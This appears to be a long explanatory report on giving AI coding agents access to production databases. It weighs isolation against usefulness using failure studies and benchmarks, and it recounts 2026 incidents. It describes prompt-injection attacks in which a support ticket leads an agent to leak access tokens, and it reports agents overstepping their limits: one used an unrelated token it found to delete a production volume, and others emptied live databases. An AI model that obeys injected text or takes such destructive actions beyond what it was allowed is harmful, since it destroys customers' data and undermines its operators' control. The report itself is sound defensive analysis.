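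Madden described the Runner as "coming soon", but its launch remains unconfirmed, so its claimed benefits are still based on its design. Prisma has already released some of the underlying checks in version 8 of its software. Each database has a marker recording its schema version, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, the migration stops before changing anything. This catches many migrations that an agent wrote against an outdated copy, but a migration meant for staging can still run on production if both are at the same version. Prisma also labels each operation by type, so a team can require a person's approval for the destructive ones.

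Testing on a full duplicate of the production database would catch faults that a small staging database misses, such as old accounts that break a rule allowing only one address per email field. But a migration that deletes the email column would run on the duplicate without error, and the service would report success. If the team then ran it in production, they could restore the backup but would lose any orders placed since it was made. No customers use the duplicate, so the test also may not show that a change will block a busy table for a minute.

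The token also needs limits. According to release notes from Prisma (2026), the same web interface can also be used to manage customers' running apps. If the agent's token can delete an app as well as request a migration, the agent still holds a powerful production credential.

The arrangements work best together. The shop's agent could find the double addresses through a read-only account and propose a migration that moves each second address into its own column. The service would test the migration on a duplicate, and a programmer would approve the final run. The agent would do most of the work without being able to change a live record by itself, though letting it read the records would still carry risk.

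### Personal data and hostile instructions

Read-only access protects records from damage but not from disclosure. As with an unmasked branch, the rows the agent reads usually reach the company that runs the model. Supabase's *Hire an agent* warns that logs and query results can contain secrets and personal information, and recommends having the agent summarise its evidence and redact sensitive values. But the agent has to read a name before it can redact it, so the name is still in the prompt even if the report omits it.

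Customers also write some of the text in a database, and they can include instructions to an agent. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack demonstrated by the security firm General Analysis. The attacker files a support ticket that tells the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket. When a developer later asks the agent to list recent tickets, it may follow those instructions and post the tokens where the attacker can read them. The database's rules about who may see which rows don't prevent this, because the agent uses an account that bypasses them.

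Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Read-only mode removes one way to send information out, since the agent can no longer write to the ticket. It also guards against destructive commands. In a demonstration described in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026), an agent deleted a table of insurance claims because it followed an instruction in a file of reusable instructions. Migdal, writing for the company Eve Security, recommends software that judges the intent of each command, but a read-only account would have blocked the deletion without needing to judge intent.

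Data may still leak in other ways. Supabase's scheduled agent has to fetch documentation from the web, so unless the harness restricts which addresses it can visit, a hostile instruction could make it request a web address containing a customer's details. Some users will also have it post reports to Linear, a system for tracking tasks. The attacker doesn't need a support ticket to plant the instruction, because anyone who sends a request to the shop's website may be able to put text into its logs.

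Supabase has tried to make the model ignore such text by wrapping query results in warnings. bilharmer reported that the warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and still ranked hostile instructions as the main concern in read-only mode. The same post, from September 2025, said that no Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP. But Supabase was still telling people to keep agents away from production at the time, and a leak by this route could easily go unnoticed.

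### Heavy queries and misleading labels

Reading can also slow the live system. Suppose each of the shop's 50 million customer rows takes up 200 bytes. Searching them all for double addresses means reading 10 gigabytes. This takes 10 seconds on a server that reads one gigabyte a second, while customers' orders compete for the same disk. If an agent tries 30 variations of the query, the searches take five minutes in total. A long read can also hold up a change to the table's structure, and other queries then wait behind that change.

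The last objection is that a "read-only" token may permit more than reading. According to Neon's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), a fault in the company's MCP server let tokens with only the "read" permission use tools that create projects and delete branches. The server had code to hide those tools, but another part of the program always reported that read-only mode was off. Neon fixed the fault in January 2026.

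A "read-only" label is sometimes accurate but covers less than people assume. Supabase's read-only setting once applied only to database tools, so an agent could still create projects and branches. One user complained to Supabase that its official connector for Claude had no read-only option and gave the model write access to every project in the organisation. At the company PocketOS, an agent did real damage with a token that had excess permissions. A team can find some of these gaps by attempting a harmless write with the agent's token before trusting it.

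### Views, masking, query limits and replicas

Supporters of read access can partly answer each objection. To protect personal data, a team can give the agent a restricted view, which is a stored query that the database presents as a table. The shop's view might contain each customer's number, country and the count of @ signs in the email field. The agent could then find the fields with double addresses without seeing the addresses themselves. But somebody has to think of counting @ signs first, so a view works better for known types of fault than for unexpected ones. A view also doesn't reduce the load on the database, which still has to read every row to produce the counts.

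Masking columns as the agent reads them would hide the customer called Null, just as masking a copy would. It also works badly on free text such as support tickets. Masking the text prevents the agent from investigating the complaints, but leaving it unmasked lets through any hostile instructions and personal details that customers have written.

Query limits address heavy reads. In Madden's example, Prisma's software stops any query that returns more than 10,000 rows or takes longer than a second. This would also stop the 10-second search for double addresses. These limits apply only to queries that go through Prisma. A user can normally raise PostgreSQL's built-in time limit with a single command, so a firm time limit needs a separate program that cancels long queries. A row limit slows bulk theft of data but doesn't prevent the theft of an access token, which fits in one row.

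A separate replica deals with load more thoroughly because the agent's queries run on another server. It also rejects every write to its data, so a mislabelled token can't alter a customer's record through it, though the token may still work on the company's other tools. The replica contains the same names and hostile tickets as production, so it answers neither of those objections. It also can't show everything about the live server. For example, PostgreSQL lists open connections separately for each server, so an agent querying the replica wouldn't see a shortage of connections on the live server.

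None of these measures reliably stops an agent from obeying a hostile ticket that it has to read. A team can instead limit what the agent can do after reading one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a control outside the model that would block any tool that sends information out or changes anything once a session has handled both private data and untrusted text. They haven't tested the design. The agent's report would still reach a person, and a ticket containing the sentence "these errors are from a planned test" could lead the agent to omit a real fault from that report.

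## How much usefulness isolation costs

Even read-only access to production carries some risk, so a team should know what it would gain by granting it. People who want to keep agents out of production expect most faults to appear in staging too, while people who want to give agents access expect staging to lack the faults that matter most.

No study found so far has directly measured how much usefulness an agent loses in isolation. Such a study would give the same agent the same tasks, once in isolation and once with production access, and compare how well the results worked in production. The available evidence covers parts of the question. Software engineers have studied which failures they can reproduce outside production and how they diagnose failures inside it, and AI researchers have tested agents on simulated outages and tools.

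### Failures that a small test can reproduce

The strongest evidence for isolation is older than AI agents. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, which are widely used to store or process data across many machines. They read the report, the developers' discussion, the logs and the fix for each failure, and reproduced 73 of them.

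"Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures" concludes that a unit test, a short program that exercises one part of the code, could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures it examines, or 77%. Almost all (98%) needed no more than three machines, although the production systems were usually much larger. About three quarters were certain to occur once the right events happened in the right order. In one HBase failure, a server lost its network connection, then came back and accepted new data while the system was moving its work elsewhere, and the new data disappeared. The developers reproduced this with a test that simulated three machines and replayed the events in that order.

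Most of the remaining failures depended on a particular operating system or library version, or on the exact timing of operations inside a program. The share for Redis was only 58%, because its test framework couldn't simulate errors such as a machine failing.

None of the 198 failures depended on specific values in users' data, but ordinary business software probably depends on its data more than these five systems do. HDFS stores a file of email addresses the same way whatever the addresses are, while the online shop's code has to interpret them, so two addresses in one field can break it. The sample also came from the projects' bug trackers, where people are less likely to report wrong settings.

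A more serious limitation is that people usually write tests like this after finding the cause. A programmer who knows about the double addresses can create such an account in staging and reproduce the missing receipts within a minute, but the shop's agent didn't know to try that. So the 77% indicates how often an isolated agent could test a fix, but not how often it could find the cause.

### How engineers find the cause

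*Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* (Sruthi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides 93 published accounts of engineers debugging production failures into 1,740 steps. The accounts cover 15 open-source systems, including HBase, HDFS and Redis. In 78.5% of the cases, the engineers made the whole diagnosis in production. They reproduced the failure elsewhere in the other 21.5%, but half of those reproductions came after they had found the cause. Reproducing the failure outside production therefore helped with the initial diagnosis in at most about one case in nine.

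These figures probably overstate the need for production. Engineers are more likely to write about difficult failures than easy ones, as Sruthi and colleagues acknowledge. Those who already have production access also have little reason to build a copy while customers are waiting, so the study's count of how often they worked without a reproduction probably includes cases where they could have used one.

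In the accounts, about 12% of the engineers' steps also collected extra information, and 11.3% changed the running system, for example by restarting a process or editing a setting. In just over half of these changes, the engineers were still unsure of the cause and were testing a guess by changing the system, which an agent with read-only access can't do. One engineer restarted a slow HDFS service to see if the delay would go away. It didn't, which ruled that service out.

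Sruthi and colleagues recorded harm from 2.6% of the experimental interventions in their sample, or about five of 196. In one case, an engineer removed a lock that seemed to be slowing a server down. The real problem was a loop that ran too many times, and removing the lock let the loop run faster and overload the server.

An isolated agent can do without some of this access if the team copies the evidence out of production. In 84% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the logs recorded every triggering event. A typical failure produced 824 log messages, which would be tedious for a person to read but manageable for an agent. But the team has to set up the copying in advance. In 8% of the information-gathering steps that Sruthi and colleagues studied, evidence from the failure was gone by the time the engineer looked, often because the system had restarted itself. About a sixth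 of the data that engineers checked for anomalies was specific to one system, such as values in its memory, and standard monitoring tools don't usually collect it.

### Incidents at Microsoft

Studies of large cloud services describe the faults that get past extensive testing. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined serious incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Software bugs caused 112 incidents in about six months of 2018, around 40% of the total. Of those bugs, 31% involved handling errors and other faults, 21% involved mismatched data formats between components, and 13% involved timing.

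The format bugs help explain why tests miss faults. In one example, an update made a service return a "not found" error instead of an empty list when it found no results, which broke the programs that relied on the service. A test that mocked the old reply would still have passed. The timing bugs often involved several machines changing the same stored data, which a test on one machine is unlikely to reproduce.

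Bugs in error handling are a weaker argument for production access because they are often easy to test for. Yuan and colleagues looked separately at 48 failures that had stopped all or most users from working, or lost most of their data. In 58% of these, simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. The developers could have run those tests in isolation but hadn't written them.

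Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022). Satarin (2023) gives the breakdown in a set of slides about the paper:

| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 27.0% |
| Failure of another service that Teams depends on | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Error during deployment | 13.2% |
| Wrong configuration | 12.5% |
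| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication | 4.6% |

Code and configuration problems caused only about 40% of the incidents. Many of the others, such as the failure of an outside service, would not have appeared even in a perfect copy of the code and the database. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without fixing any code or configuration, most often by returning to an earlier version or changing the infrastructure. An agent that could only write code in staging would have been little help with those repairs.

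But these percentages describe only the faults that testing missed. If Microsoft's tests caught 950 faults and 50 became incidents, a study of incidents would examine only the 50. Neither study reports how many faults the tests caught, so neither can show how often an isolated environment is good enough. Better tests might also have prevented some of the Teams incidents, since the reports identified testing as something to automate in about 32% of them.

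### Agents and simulated outages

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more realistic benchmarks for operations agents. It runs complete applications with simulated users, introduces faults, and gives an agent access to logs, performance measurements and commands that change the system. The agent must explain the failure and then repair it. A language model scores the explanation against a checklist, and programs check whether the system has recovered.

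Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and a specialist agent called Stratus on 90 problems, using models that included Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the agent and model, the agents diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the failures and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. They handled faults in the applications well, but did much worse when the cause was in the operating system or hardware, or when several failures overlapped. Results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure. Unrelated disturbances also misled the agents.

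This is a reason to distrust results from simpler benchmarks. According to Clark and colleagues, two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, mostly introduce a single application fault into an otherwise quiet system. An agent that does well there may do much worse in production, where several things can go wrong at once.

But SREGym is itself an isolated environment, and it can reproduce faults that people associate with production. In one problem, the benchmark sends 3,000 requests a second to a hotel booking application that gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processor makes all the requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the strain has passed. Staging with no traffic would never show this failure, but adding enough artificial load can reproduce it if someone knows which conditions to create.

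Other benchmarks give agents recorded data from an outage, which is similar to giving an isolated agent exported logs. OpenRCA supplies files of measurements, logs and request histories, and the agent writes code to search them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports low accuracy across existing methods. It also reports that OpenRCA's own agent often left some files unread and settled on the first anomaly it found. Live access wouldn't necessarily help an agent that hasn't read all the data it already has.

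The harness, the software around the model, may be part of the problem. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also tests diagnosis from recordings, and according to its subtitle, simple harnesses outperform specialised diagnostic agents. A team whose agent fails on exported logs could therefore try a different harness before giving the agent a production credential.

Ang and colleagues found a similar problem outside operations work. Their LakeQA benchmark has more than 1,000 questions whose answers lie in a collection of about 40 million documents. None of the seven leading models they tested answered more than 23% correctly, mainly because they didn't find the right data. Ang and colleagues conclude that agents increasingly fail for lack of information rather than poor reasoning. This supports giving agents better information, but these models already had access to the documents, and more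 access can also mean more material to search.

None of these studies had the same agent investigate an incident first from a recording and then live. Companies that sell operations agents haven't provided this comparison either.

### Simulated tools and real ones

Researchers who test agents on office and personal tasks face a similar choice between real and simulated services. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) places existing benchmarks on a range from fully simulated tools to real applications with realistic contents. It uses 604 real tools in 32 applications because simulations leave out many of the difficulties of working with live software.

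*MCP-Persona* (2026) measures part of that difference. It compares the real responses in 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, with those of two simulations, one built from the documentation alone and the other from observations of how the tools behaved. The simulation built from observations was about three times as close to the real responses on two measures of text similarity. The one built from documentation tended to return generic error messages where the real service gave specific codes. This suggests that a team should record a real service's behaviour before writing a mock, but the comparison did not test whether agents completed more tasks as a result.

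*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' success by testing 21 models on the same 199 short tasks, first under clean conditions and then with problems modelled on faults that users of agent software had reported. Most of the models were small, with up to 32 billion parameters, but OpenAI's o4-mini was also included.

| What the researchers changed | Example | Loss of accuracy |
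|---|---|---|
| The text the model read | A typing error in the request | Under 5% |
| Information for choosing a tool | A misleading description | About 40% |
| The result of the first tool call | A timeout or a refused login | About 30% |

The third row is the most relevant to mocks, which usually respond immediately and without errors. The researchers made the first call fail every time, but the average loss in real use would depend on how often calls fail. If 2% of calls fail and each failure reduces the chance of success by 30%, a task with one call loses 0.6% of its success rate. A task with 50 calls loses about 26% if the failures have independent effects, so a small imperfection in a mock can matter a great deal for long tasks.

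These results show that an agent's score in a clean environment may overstate how well it will do in production, but not that production access would improve its work. The models did worse as their tools became more realistic. A team that wants its agent to cope with timeouts could add them to its mocks without giving the agent a production credential.

### A fair comparison

A proper test would keep the agent fixed and change only its environment. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, called the Agentic Living Lab. The tester fixes the agent, task, permissions and definition of success, then replaces one part of the environment with a more or less realistic version. In the paper's example, an agent schedules work for a factory machine. The tester first represents the machine with simple rules, then with a more detailed simulation of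 its behaviour.

Before interpreting the results, the tester lists everything else the replacement changed, including timing, what the agent can observe and whether it can undo its actions. Each difference may leave the comparison intact, require a caveat or invalidate the comparison. For example, a change in who has authority to act can invalidate it, because the test would then measure the effect of permissions as well as realism.

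Wang and colleagues offer a design and some supporting software, but no experimental results. They say the effect of moving an agent between environments is still an open question.

The shop could apply the method to new customer complaints. One copy of the agent would investigate each complaint in staging, and another would investigate it through a read-only connection to production. Neither copy could change data, so a difference in permissions wouldn't distort the result. A programmer who didn't know which copy had written which report would then judge whether each had found the cause.

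If the staging agent finds the cause 60% of the time and the production agent 75%, the comparison would need about 150 complaints in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if both agents investigate the same complaints and tend to succeed on the same ones. A small shop might take a year to collect enough complaints, but a large hosting company could do it within days.

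### Which tasks need production

Until someone runs such a test, a team can estimate the loss by asking what each task needs:

| Task | What it needs from production | What an isolated environment can supply | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change with local effects | Usually nothing | The code and its tests | Unusual records that nobody knows about |
| Schema change | Existing records, and the programs that use them | A full database branch and a preview environment | Other queries running during the change |
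| Integration with an outside service | The service's actual behaviour | A test account or recorded responses | Old transactions and recent changes to the service |
| Performance work | Table sizes and customer load | A full branch with artificial traffic | How customers really behave |
| Live incident response | Current evidence, and often permission to act | Exported logs and measurements | Unrecorded evidence, and the repair itself |

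No study gives a percentage for any of these rows, but the evidence supports a rough order. Local code changes probably lose the least usefulness to isolation. Clark and colleagues repeat a claim that 43% of code changes made by AI get through testing and cause problems in production. Even if that is accurate, we would need a comparable figure for agents with production access to tell whether isolation was the reason.

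For testing schema changes, a complete copy of the system matters more than access to production. At Azure, 40% of the format bugs, or about nine of the 112 incidents, involved components that expected different formats for a shared file or table. An agent that tests a new column on a database branch could miss such a conflict if the program that reads the column isn't running there. A preview environment that includes both the program that writes the column and the one that reads it could expose the conflict.

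Isolation probably reduces an agent's usefulness more for integrations. The other 60% of the format bugs came from services that changed how they replied to requests. The agent could still do much of the work with a test account, but someone should check the first live transactions.

For performance work, the usefulness lost to isolation depends on how well the team can imitate its production traffic. The SREGym example shows that this is possible for a known kind of overload. The study by Yuan and colleagues offers little reassurance about performance problems, because only 12 of its 198 failures were severe slowdowns.

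Isolation reduces an agent's usefulness most in live incident response. Exported logs may be enough for a diagnosis, but restarting a server or going back to an earlier version means changing production. The agent can still propose the step for a person to carry out, but this adds some delay.

A team can't always tell in advance which kind of task it has. The missing receipts looked like an ordinary bug, and the fix was a local change that an agent could test in staging. Only the search for the cause needed real records. If the team had classified the task by the fix alone, it would have concluded that isolation didn't make the agent less useful.

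## Whether separation holds once an agent works inside it

A team that gives up some of an agent's usefulness for safety gets that safety only if the agent has no way to act on production. In 2026, at least three developers lost the contents of a live database while an agent was doing ordinary development work. Each time, a token or an address connected that work to production.

### PocketOS and the domain token

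PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

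Crane's team had assumed the token could do very little. They had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which their services appear, but it had authority over the company's whole Railway account. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have protected PocketOS. The ones Abdelwahab describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, and he mentions no limit to one kind of action, so a token for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's storage.

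Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but its API deleted at once. Railway kept the recent backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

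He published his account before he knew the outcome. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy his colleagues used. In Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Railway spokesperson blames much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone was already handling the case.

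Crane and Railway agree about the command but not about who was at fault. Railway's spokesperson described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token calling an old part of the API. But Railway's staff knew how that part behaved. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard.

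When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Like the messages after the Replit deletion, this may be a plausible story written afterwards. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule covered it only in spirit. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the production volume's identifier while working in staging.

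### GPT-5.6 Sol and the test address

Bruno Lemos, a developer, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate seed data (sample database records for testing) on his own machine. According to *Incident 1672* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that included the command `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. In PostgreSQL, this command empties the `users` table and every table that refers to it. At the online shop, the same command on the customer table would also delete the orders.

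The project's setting for the test database address pointed at the live database, hosted by Neon. On 13 July Lemos posted that the model had deleted his whole production database.

This is his own account of what happened. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the model writes that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Neither his post nor the catalogue's summary mentions a recovery, though he may have been able to recover the data by branching from a point before the deletion.

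Tests commonly empty their own database so that each run starts from the same state. Anyone who ran these tests with that address would have lost the same data, so the case is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is especially dangerous. Lemos wrote that no other model had done this to him, but earlier models may not have run the tests, or someone may have changed the address recently. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* also cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Still, a careful agent could have checked the address before running tests that delete data.

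OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files without permission and called these rare cases an honest mistake (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*). According to the more detailed explanation quoted in Willison (2026), users in most of those cases had let Codex run with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that names the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A sandbox that restricts which folders an agent can change would limit that damage, but it would have protected Lemos's database only if it also restricted network connections.

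### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

In the third case, the developer had deliberately given the agent production access. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. While reworking some pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the schema on its own. The boundary failed inside the migration tool, which expected one address for a real database and another for a disposable one.

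The tool was Prisma. As Madden explains, versions before Prisma 8 plan a migration with the help of a second database, the shadow database:

1. Prisma empties the shadow database without asking.
2. It replays the project's old migrations there, to work out what structure the real database should have.
3. It uses the result to plan the next change.

Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself. Many hosted services don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. On 28 July the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

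All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov credits backups and data that survived elsewhere.

Almost everything known about the case comes from one pseudonymous post, but the mechanism is well documented. Prisma's manual warns that using the same address for both databases may delete all the data. The agent's error is clearer than in Lemos's case because the agent chose the address itself. A person approving each command might have missed the mistake too, because "diff" normally means a comparison that changes nothing.

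### Links to the original files

An agent can cross a boundary without any credential. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case from September, based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. A developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a mirror, a second copy of a project's files. The project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote another to clear files away first. Some folders in the mirror were links, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent's script protected the linked folders but not the folders inside them, which belonged to the original project.

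The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. The agent had copied 7,332 of them from an older mirror, so the developer lost 48,218. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which stores a project's history, so the developer couldn't restore the files from it.

AI laboratories have made similar mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the systems of real organisations during security evaluations that were supposed to be closed. The company had misconfigured the test environments.

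### One remaining connection

In each case, people trusted a name such as "staging", "test", "shadow" or "mirror", while something behind that name still led to the original:

| Case | What seemed separate | What led to the live data | A precaution that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The staging environment | A token in an unrelated file | Searching the agent's files for tokens and checking what each can do |
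| GPT-5.6 Sol | The test database | Its address | Comparing the test address with production's |
| Claude Opus 5 | The disposable database | The live address, which the agent supplied | Giving the agent no live address |
| Mirror | The second copy of the files | Links to the originals | Listing links that lead outside the copy |

Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. That may be true, but PocketOS's staff stored the token and misjudged what it could do.

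A leftover connection can remain harmless for a long time because nobody uses it. Suppose one development task in 500 would touch it. A programmer who does two tasks a day would take an average of about 250 working days, roughly a year, to touch it. Agents doing 40 tasks a day would take less than three weeks. A team may therefore discover an old mistake soon after it adopts agents, even if the agents are no more careless than its programmers.

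These cases can't show how often separation fails, since nobody posts about an agent that looked for production and couldn't reach it.

### Whether to check every tool

In *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, Tian Pan concludes that a team has to check separation for each of an agent's tools. Before agents, he argues, an application in staging usually got all its credentials from one store, so a team could check them together. An agent loads many tools, and each tool's credentials may be wherever the tool's author put them. His main example, the forgotten production email key, is an unverified anecdote, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

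Simple arithmetic supports Pan's argument. If each tool independently has a 2% chance of holding a production credential by mistake, an agent with 20 tools has a 33% chance of holding at least one. Pan adds that an agent with 19 harmless tools and one live one is not 95% safe but "0% safe" for any plan that uses the live tool. That is too strong, because the harm depends on what the tool can do. In his own story, a later check found an analytics tool that had been counting staging activity in the production figures, which is far less serious than a live payment key.

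The documented incidents suggest that checking each tool's assigned credentials isn't enough. PocketOS's agent found a key in a file and used it in an ordinary command. Lemos's live address was in the project's test settings, and the links in the mirror were part of the file system. All three agents could have passed an inspection of their tools' assigned credentials. An agent that can run commands can use any credential it can read and connect to any address the network allows, so the team has to check those credentials and addresses as well.

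Pan suggests two checks that a team could extend in this way. One computes a short code, or fingerprint, from each credential and compares it with those of the approved staging credentials. Running this check on every file the agent could read could have flagged PocketOS's token. The other check calls each tool with a fake recipient and records where the request would go. The shop could also run its whole test suite with outgoing connections blocked and logged. An attempt to reach the live database would appear in the log before any test had deleted a record.

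Pan also wants the harness to refuse to start if a tool isn't approved for the agent's environment. He advises against adding "(STAGING)" to a tool's description, because the agent would still rely on the label after someone changed the key behind it. Having the harness check a declaration is better, but the declaration can also go out of date, so the team has to repeat the checks whenever it adds a tool or changes a credential.

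### Separate accounts

A team can put staging and production in separate accounts with the hosting company. A token from the staging account then has no authority over production, whatever the agent guesses about the token's scope. The hosting company enforces the limit, so the team doesn't have to rely on every developer choosing the right kind of token.

Sharing infrastructure removes this protection. Chandler describes how Alexey Grigorev, founder of the data community DataTalks.Club, tried in March to build a new website on infrastructure that the community's course platform already used. His agent, Claude Code, mistakenly created duplicates, tried to delete them, and deleted the production database as well. Grigorev paid for faster support, and AWS restored the data within 24 hours. If the new site had been in a separate account, and the agent had had no credential for the old account,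 it could have destroyed only the new site.

Separate accounts wouldn't have been enough for PocketOS. If its developers needed the token to manage production's domains, the token would have belonged to the production account and could still have been in a file the agent could read. A developer who is logged in to both accounts on one laptop creates the same problem, because an agent running as that user may be able to use both logins.

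### Secrets out of reach

So the team also has to keep production secrets away from the agent. It could run the agent on a separate machine or under its own user account, with access only to the project's files and the staging credentials. Finding every secret that has already leaked into a file is harder. Pan cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted nearly 29 million new secrets in public code changes in 2025. That count excludes private projects and unpublished files, such as the one that held PocketOS's token.

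Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the agent receives a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk. Abdelwahab says the server's fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is an overstatement, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool, and one with a shell can still find an old token on the same laptop.

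Replit's *Production databases* describes a setup in which `DATABASE_URL` has a different value in each environment. Because the name is the same everywhere, a program running in development can't pick the production setting by mistake. But if someone pastes the live address into development, nobody can tell from the name that it is wrong.

Blocking connections from the agent's machine to production would help with databases, which usually have their own addresses, but it works less well with a hosting company's API. PocketOS's token gave control of every environment through the same Railway address, so blocking that address would also have prevented legitimate work on staging.

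### Databases that identify themselves

Tools can also check which database they have reached before changing it. Madden presents Prisma 8's schema-version marker as protection against a wrong connection string. But the marker doesn't identify the environment, so a tool can't use it to distinguish staging from production when both schemas are up to date.

Other changes in Prisma 8 are more directly relevant to the Claude Opus 5 case. The new version has no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema, without connecting to any database, so the agent would not have had to supply the address of a disposable one. Prisma 8 also has no command for resetting a database. Its command for updating a development database stops if a change would destroy data and lists each deletion. An agent can still approve the listed changes, but only those, by adding `-y`. Teams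 that need features not yet available in Prisma 8 will have to keep the older design until they are.

Prisma 8 would probably not have prevented the other two database losses. It can reject a deletion that doesn't specify which rows to remove, but Madden doesn't mention `TRUNCATE`, the command that emptied Lemos's tables. PocketOS's agent deleted the storage underneath the database, which Prisma doesn't control. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the production password from opening its own connection.

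For a more direct check, the shop could add a one-row table to each database containing the word "production" or "test". The cleanup script would read this row first and stop unless it found "test". This would have worked for Lemos even with the wrong address in his settings, provided the cleanup ran through such a script. Copying production would copy the label too, so the team would have to change it on every new branch. If someone forgot, the check would block tests on a harmless copy, which is a much less serious mistake than running them on the live database.

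### Delayed deletion

The repairs so far make it less likely that an agent will reach production, and delayed deletion limits the damage if one does. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups. If these changes had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

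A deleted volume can be recovered only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume of old invoices at 17:00 on Friday and the shop's staff return at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the volume can no longer be recovered. Staff may overlook the loss of an archive more easily than the loss of a live database.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a volume. In docrocket-mad's support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had lost data to a command run inside the database. No volume had been deleted, so there was none to restore, and the customer asked Railway to look for a copy in its disaster backups. A delay on volume deletion would not have protected against Lemos's `TRUNCATE` command either.

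### Backups in another place

Backups protect against more kinds of loss, but only if the agent can't destroy them along with the original. Crane objected that Railway's ordinary backups were in the volume they were meant to protect. The developer with the mirror had a similar problem, because the project's history was in a folder inside the project. A copy is safer in another account, under a credential the agent can't read. The production system may need permission to add backups there, but it doesn't need to be able to delete old ones.

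The team also has to know it can restore the copy. After his loss, Grigorev began daily restore tests, kept more backups in more places, and turned on a setting that blocks deletion of important infrastructure. He listed no changes to the agent itself.

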